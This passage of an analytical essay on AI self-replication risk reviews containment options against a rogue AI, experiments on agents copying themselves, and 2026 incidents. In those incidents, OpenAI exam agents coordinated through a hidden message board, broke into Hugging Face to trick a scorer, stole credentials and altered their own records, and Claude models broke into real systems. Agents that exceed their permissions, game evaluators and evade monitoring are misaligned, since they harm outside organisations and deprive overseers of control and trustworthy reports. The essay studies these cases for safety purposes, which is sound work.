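The second option is to shut down the internet. One way is to disable the servers at the top of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of their twelve operators have headquarters in the United States and the other three in allied countries, so Vermeer thinks this may be the more tractable approach, but doubts that it would stop a capable AI. Halting the routing of traffic would require control of nearly all the largest network companies, most of which are probably outside the United States. Physically disconnecting everything is not feasible because more than 1,500 exchange points and 600 undersea cables are in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important cables could disrupt most traffic, but it would do enormous harm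 to hospitals, banks and everybody else.

The third option is to use other AI systems against the rogue one. "Digital vermin" would spread to machines and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, while "hunter/killer AI" would look for copies and delete them. Defenders could run these tools on whole data centres, whereas the rogue AI would have to use whatever machines it could find. But a tool may need so much freedom to defeat the rogue AI that people couldn't reliably control it, and it could then become a second problem. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other two options, but still highly speculative.

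In the growth equation, a pulse cuts N once. If it destroyed 90% of the copies and the rest kept doubling every three days, their number would recover in about ten days. An internet shutdown lowers b while it lasts, but it leaves existing copies running and may also lower r, because people would have to coordinate the clean-up without the internet. Only hunter/killer AI would directly raise r, and its capacity could grow with the outbreak.

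Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work against an AI that has spread worldwide, so prevention is most important, and that governments should plan together beforehand. These conclusions apply to the extreme case. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, and notes that they would probably be better wherever defenders can identify specific targets.

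Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes matching the response to the incident. If control is lost by accident, for instance because many AI systems interact too fast for people to follow, automatic circuit-breakers should halt them, as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash. If an AI is deliberately working against people, the response should escalate. Responders would first monitor systems more closely and isolate particular ones, then shut down parts of networks and deny the AI computing power, and finally switch off power and production, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse.

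Gruetzemacher distinguishes between containment, which stops the incident from continuing, and neutralising the threat. The threat has to be neutralised before containment is lifted, or the surviving copies can resume. The longer neutralisation takes, the longer society has to do without whatever the authorities switched off. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends investing in food supplies, medicines and backup power, partly because leaders are more likely to order a shutdown in time if they know people can get through it.

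### Could anyone switch it off?

Anthropic's researchers warn that a replicator on household devices would be hard to stop because there is "no centralized point to shut off". ABC News reports that they recommend making devices harder to infect and preparing for a world in which such replicators "are here to stay". Jeffrey Ladish, the director of Palisade Research, warns in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* that soon "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI", because it could spread its weights across thousands of machines worldwide.

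The opposing view is that slow, costly copies are easy enough to contain. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, told The Guardian that the test environments were "like soft jelly in many cases". O'Reilly expects the results to look much less frightening in a real company with even a medium level of monitoring.

Much of this disagreement is about different kinds of copy. O'Reilly is right about a large model on a company's servers, where someone is monitoring the network and can shut the model down. Nobody monitors most television boxes, and Conficker's history suggests infections on them could last for years. At present, such copies would be slow and not very capable. Ladish's prediction requires a model that is both powerful and able to run on thousands of machines without their owners noticing, and no test has yet demonstrated such a model.

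How decentralised a replicator is also depends on its design. For example, defenders could have crippled the worm that Guan and colleagues built by finding the few machines with suitable chips.

### Removal as a choke point

Removal passes the first of the four tests because every copy has to survive for replication to last, including copies of open-weight models and copies on stolen or donated machines.

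Copies on hijacked home devices would be hard to remove, because the devices could have millions of owners in many countries. Cloud companies can switch off copies in their own data centres, and banks can freeze accounts that pay for them, but neither can remove copies from these devices. The March 2026 operation against botnets needed three governments and about twenty companies, and it mainly targeted the botnets' servers.

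Copies of large models are easier to detect because they use a lot of electricity and expensive hardware, and the hardware's owners can measure that use. Copies of small models may be detectable only through what they do, such as trying to infect another machine.

The fourth test, whether the block holds under repeated attempts, is the hardest to pass because a single surviving copy could restart the outbreak. If defenders have a 99% chance of finding and deleting each copy, independently of the others, they have a 90% chance of removing all the copies when there are ten, a 37% chance when there are 100, and about a one in 23,000 chance when there are 1,000. On average, ten of the 1,000 would survive. If those doubled every three days, there would be 1,000 again in 20 days, unless owners had repaired their machines in the meantime.

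## What have AI systems done without being told to?

In nearly every replication test so far, testers told the system to copy itself, so the results measure capability, not propensity. Evidence on whether a system would try unprompted comes from accidents and from tests whose instructions don't mention copying.

In late 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, which had by then studied more than 30 advanced systems, wrote that there was "not yet evidence" of models attempting to replicate spontaneously. But tests can easily miss rare behaviour. If testers see no attempt in 3,000 runs, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a company that starts a million agent runs would get about 1,000 attempts. Copying itself may also be of no use to a model in a short test.

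### When copies help with the job

In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave models a task in which replication was useful. Each agent ran an online service on a cluster, a group of machines managed as one. When requests surged, the agent had to bring the response time back below 50 milliseconds. The instructions did not mention replication, but the agent could use a standard command to start more copies of its own service.

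More than half of the 21 models showed what Zhang and colleagues call a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication. "Uncontrolled" here means only that the agent made more copies than the job required. The table gives results for some of the models, each with ten runs.

| Model | Runs with at least one new copy | Runs with more copies than needed | New copies in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
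| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 10% | 38 |
| o4-mini | 90% | 60% | 32 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning first | 100% | 80% | 38 |
| Qwen3-32B, not reasoning first | 100% | 100% | 44 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 66 |

Claude Sonnet 4 copied itself in every run but counts as low-risk because it made only the two new copies the task required each time. GPT-4o made too many copies in only one of its ten runs, but that run must have produced at least 20, since the other nine produced at most 18 in total.

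The set-up explains much of the headline result. A run counted as complete only if at least three copies ended up running, so a model that never replicated would have failed the task. A human engineer would also add copies, and these copies stayed on the cluster the agent had been put in charge of. Only making too many copies counts against a model, and that could be bad estimation. The Qwen3 models overshot less often when they reasoned before acting, which fits that explanation, though the difference was only two runs in ten.

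I find one variation of the test more worrying than the headline result. Zhang and colleagues told the agents not to use any cluster resources, even though the job required them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself entirely, and o4-mini went from copying itself in 90% of runs to 20%. But Claude Sonnet 4 copied itself in all ten runs, and Qwen3-32B without reasoning did so in nine. So a model that looked safe on the main measure ignored an explicit ban to finish the job.

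Another variation added a threat of shutdown to the instructions. None of the four models tested this way copied itself more often than before, so these runs give no sign that the models copied themselves to survive.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes an earlier test of the same kind and calls an agent's decision to add copies "autonomous intent", because it had no external command to do so. That seems too strong when the agent's job is to keep a service fast and adding copies is the obvious way to do it. The results also don't contradict the UK institute's statement, since the situation strongly suggested replication even though nobody told these agents to do it.

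### The exam behind the Hugging Face attack

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 went much further outside their instructions. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which each task requires the agent to use a given software flaw to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. The instructions allowed only that flaw and warned that other methods would fail.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full abilities, so it ran them without the safeguards it uses in its products and let some work for days. From July 7, it started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone.

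Some of the agents that got stuck found they could leave messages for one another in an internal service that supplied software packages. Two METR researchers and Redwood Research's chief scientist later studied these messages at OpenAI's offices. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board by July 13, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Around 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

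Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had the answers to the ExploitGym tasks when they attacked Hugging Face, contrary to the early explanation that they were trying to get them. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they had also read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained each flag and fail them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it.

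Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 mentioned the scorer in their reasoning and 89 mentioned solutions or other agents' exam records. An AI system classified this reasoning, and the investigators had no time to check its work in detail. OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flag, so the agents could have submitted what they had and received full marks. Some agents also tampered with records of their own actions, apparently to deceive the scorer rather than people.

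The agents' written reasoning shows that they knew the attack was outside their task. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, not Hugging Face's systems. A few refused to take part, and when one agent suggested emailing the owner of a private dataset, another objected and the first dropped the idea. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack quickly joined in. The investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did.

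OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to training. Some training tasks were accidentally impossible, and rewarding agents that cheated on them made cheating more likely. The company had also trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. As early as May 12, an agent in training left a note asking others to upload a file it lacked. On ExploitGym, the agents that could reason for longest were the most likely to join the board, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198 that no model had solved.

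The outside investigation has limits that matter for judging propensity. It lasted six days and covered about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. That model was one of the two under investigation, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. The agreed scope also excluded whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, such as copying themselves if that had helped.

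### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI had several chances to catch the agents before July 8, when they reached the internet from the exam. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and others getting internet access they weren't supposed to have. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders at OpenAI traced to an earlier ExploitGym run that was using a message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

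On July 4 the agents' activity overloaded the package service. Responders found that somebody had gained administrator access to the service. They rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages on the board. The response leaders did not realise what the board had been for. Tests resumed on July 7, and the agents had a new board the next day.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself, locked the agents out on July 13 and announced the attack on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. An alert on July 19 led to the agents, which were then breaking into OpenAI's own systems. On July 20, responders found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI made its involvement public on July 21. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish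 reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, emphasises that OpenAI did not know about the breach for about a week.

OpenAI responded to the incident much faster than it had detected it. It stopped the active ExploitGym runs shortly after investigating the alert, and by July 25 it had halted all training and use of the research model and its derivatives. OpenAI (2026) says it also encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access. It paused some training of its newest models, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

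OpenAI is tightening its security and monitoring. Its new training tasks also reward agents for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping.

### Where the incident falls on the chain

The agents took credentials, private data and four code repositories from Hugging Face. OpenAI does not report that they took any model's weights or set up a copy of a model elsewhere. By that account, the first stage of the replication chain, getting the weights out, did not occur.

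The agents' actions more closely resembled the second stage, acquiring compute. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and took control of a testing environment that another company's customer had rented, which they used as a base. But these machines only carried out commands, and the agents still depended on OpenAI's processors. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at once, including the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended their runs. Activity dropped sharply, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents a day later.

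The third stage did not happen either, because there were no copies of the model. The fourth, surviving removal, has a partial parallel in that agents left notes and tools for others, so their work outlasted them. The agent that started the July board handed its files to a new agent with the same task and more time left. On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material left from the earlier intrusion and used it to regain administrator access. Stopping an agent does not undo what it has left on other machines, so OpenAI also had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

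The message board also made repeated attempts more dangerous, because every agent could benefit when one succeeded. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them where hundreds of others could use them.

### Claude and the test that was online

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked its own hacking tests for similar cases, reviewing 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. On July 30 it announced that it had found three incidents, in each of which Claude had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's production systems. TechSpot reports that the incidents spanned six runs and involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model.

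Claude's task was to find a flag hidden on another machine, using any method it chose. The instructions described a fictional scenario and said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access. In fact, it was connected to the internet because of a misconfiguration at Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environment. As at OpenAI, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its products.

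Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that rate does not measure how often Claude would attack a real system. Claude could only attack one in runs where it came across one, and the total does not show how many such runs there were.

These cases are also weaker evidence of propensity than OpenAI's, since Claude had been told to break in and that nothing was real. But it carried on without being told to when evidence suggested the systems were real. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) covers these three incidents and a fourth. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. METR has agreed to investigate independently, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

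Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the internet access was intentional. The UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 access for a test, and the model then took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute reported this on August 4.

The July cases come before the first stage of the chain. Claude broke into systems, but it had no barrier to escape because it already had internet access. None of this requires moving a model's weights. In one of the incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Such a package could spread the model's code to other people's machines, but a package of ordinary size is too small to hold the model itself.

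### METR's assessment of four companies

Several months before these incidents, METR had examined whether AI companies' own agents could start a rogue deployment, which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to private information about how they used and monitored AI.

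METR assessed which harmful actions agents could take (means), whether they might attempt them (motive), and whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards (opportunity). It concluded that in February and March 2026 internal agents plausibly had all three for small rogue deployments. The agents did not have the means to make those deployments highly robust, meaning able to withstand serious efforts to find and stop them. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* attributes this to a lack of strategic judgement and reliability.

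The word "plausibly" matters because METR did not report finding a rogue deployment at any of the companies. Motive, in METR's sense, also doesn't require a wish to escape or take power. The July agents are an example of how little might be enough, since hundreds of them attacked another company to pass an exam.

The OpenAI incident does not quite fit METR's definition, because staff had started the agents and given them permission to run, though they didn't know about the joint project the agents had set up. As a rough test, it still supports METR's conclusion. The agents had the means and an apparent motive, and unmonitored exam runs gave them the opportunity. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it could end their activity within days. OpenAI was vulnerable before that, because even a project that couldn't withstand an investigation could continue while nobody was investigating.

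METR expected possible rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. Its finding covers last winter's models, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger ones since.

The assessment also depended on the companies' cooperation. Any of them could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its private information, and they could redact or anonymise what they had shared. The companies had no right to approve the final report, and METR stands by its conclusions, but it says it sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to them. The absence of a reported problem at a particular company therefore doesn't show that there was none.

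### Warning or ordinary failure?

OpenAI calls the July incident a "warning shot". It believes capable agents can now get around technical controls, work together through unapproved channels and take dangerous actions that no person directed. It expects many other companies' models, including openly available ones, to have similar abilities soon.

In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos describes the breach as "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and argues that long-established security practices still determine the outcome. A lot of evidence supports this. OpenAI let supposedly isolated agents use a shared service connected to the internet, and Anthropic had no barrier in place at all. OpenAI also did not run its reasoning monitors on the exam, and its staff let an earlier run continue after an alert. Somebody had also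 left working Hugging Face credentials in public.

Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* reports one analyst's view that neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's models would have hacked anybody without prompting, and that it is unclear whether models are really escaping on their own. This fairly describes Claude's three July cases, but it is less convincing for OpenAI's agents, whose instructions limited them to one flaw in one program and which wrote that Hugging Face was out of bounds.

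The two readings mostly explain different things. Poor containment explains how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them then attacked somebody. A company could fix every containment fault McKerchar blames and still have a model that searches for new ones.

OpenAI's later experiments suggest that the agents' conduct can also be changed. Models were over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems during ExploitGym when they ran with the harness and standing instructions from OpenAI's products. That may not be enough when a company runs thousands of agents. If 700 of 30,000 agents had joined an attack before, a hundredfold reduction would still leave seven, and on July 10 a single agent found the credentials.

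The July agents provide some reassuring evidence about replication. They had internet access for days, stolen cloud credentials and control of other people's machines, yet OpenAI reports no attempt to set up a copy of the model. They also did not behave as if survival mattered most to them. Several agreed to experiments likely to ruin or end their own runs because the results would help the other agents.

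However, a second copy of the model would not have helped the agents pass the exam. They went after things that seemed useful for it, and 66 of the 100 agents whose reasons Wijk and colleagues classified were interested in shared infrastructure or credentials. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, copies did help with the job. Models made them readily, and three of the four tested under a ban on copying still made some. An agent may therefore replicate without any desire to spread or survive if its task is hard, a copy would help, and nothing stops it.
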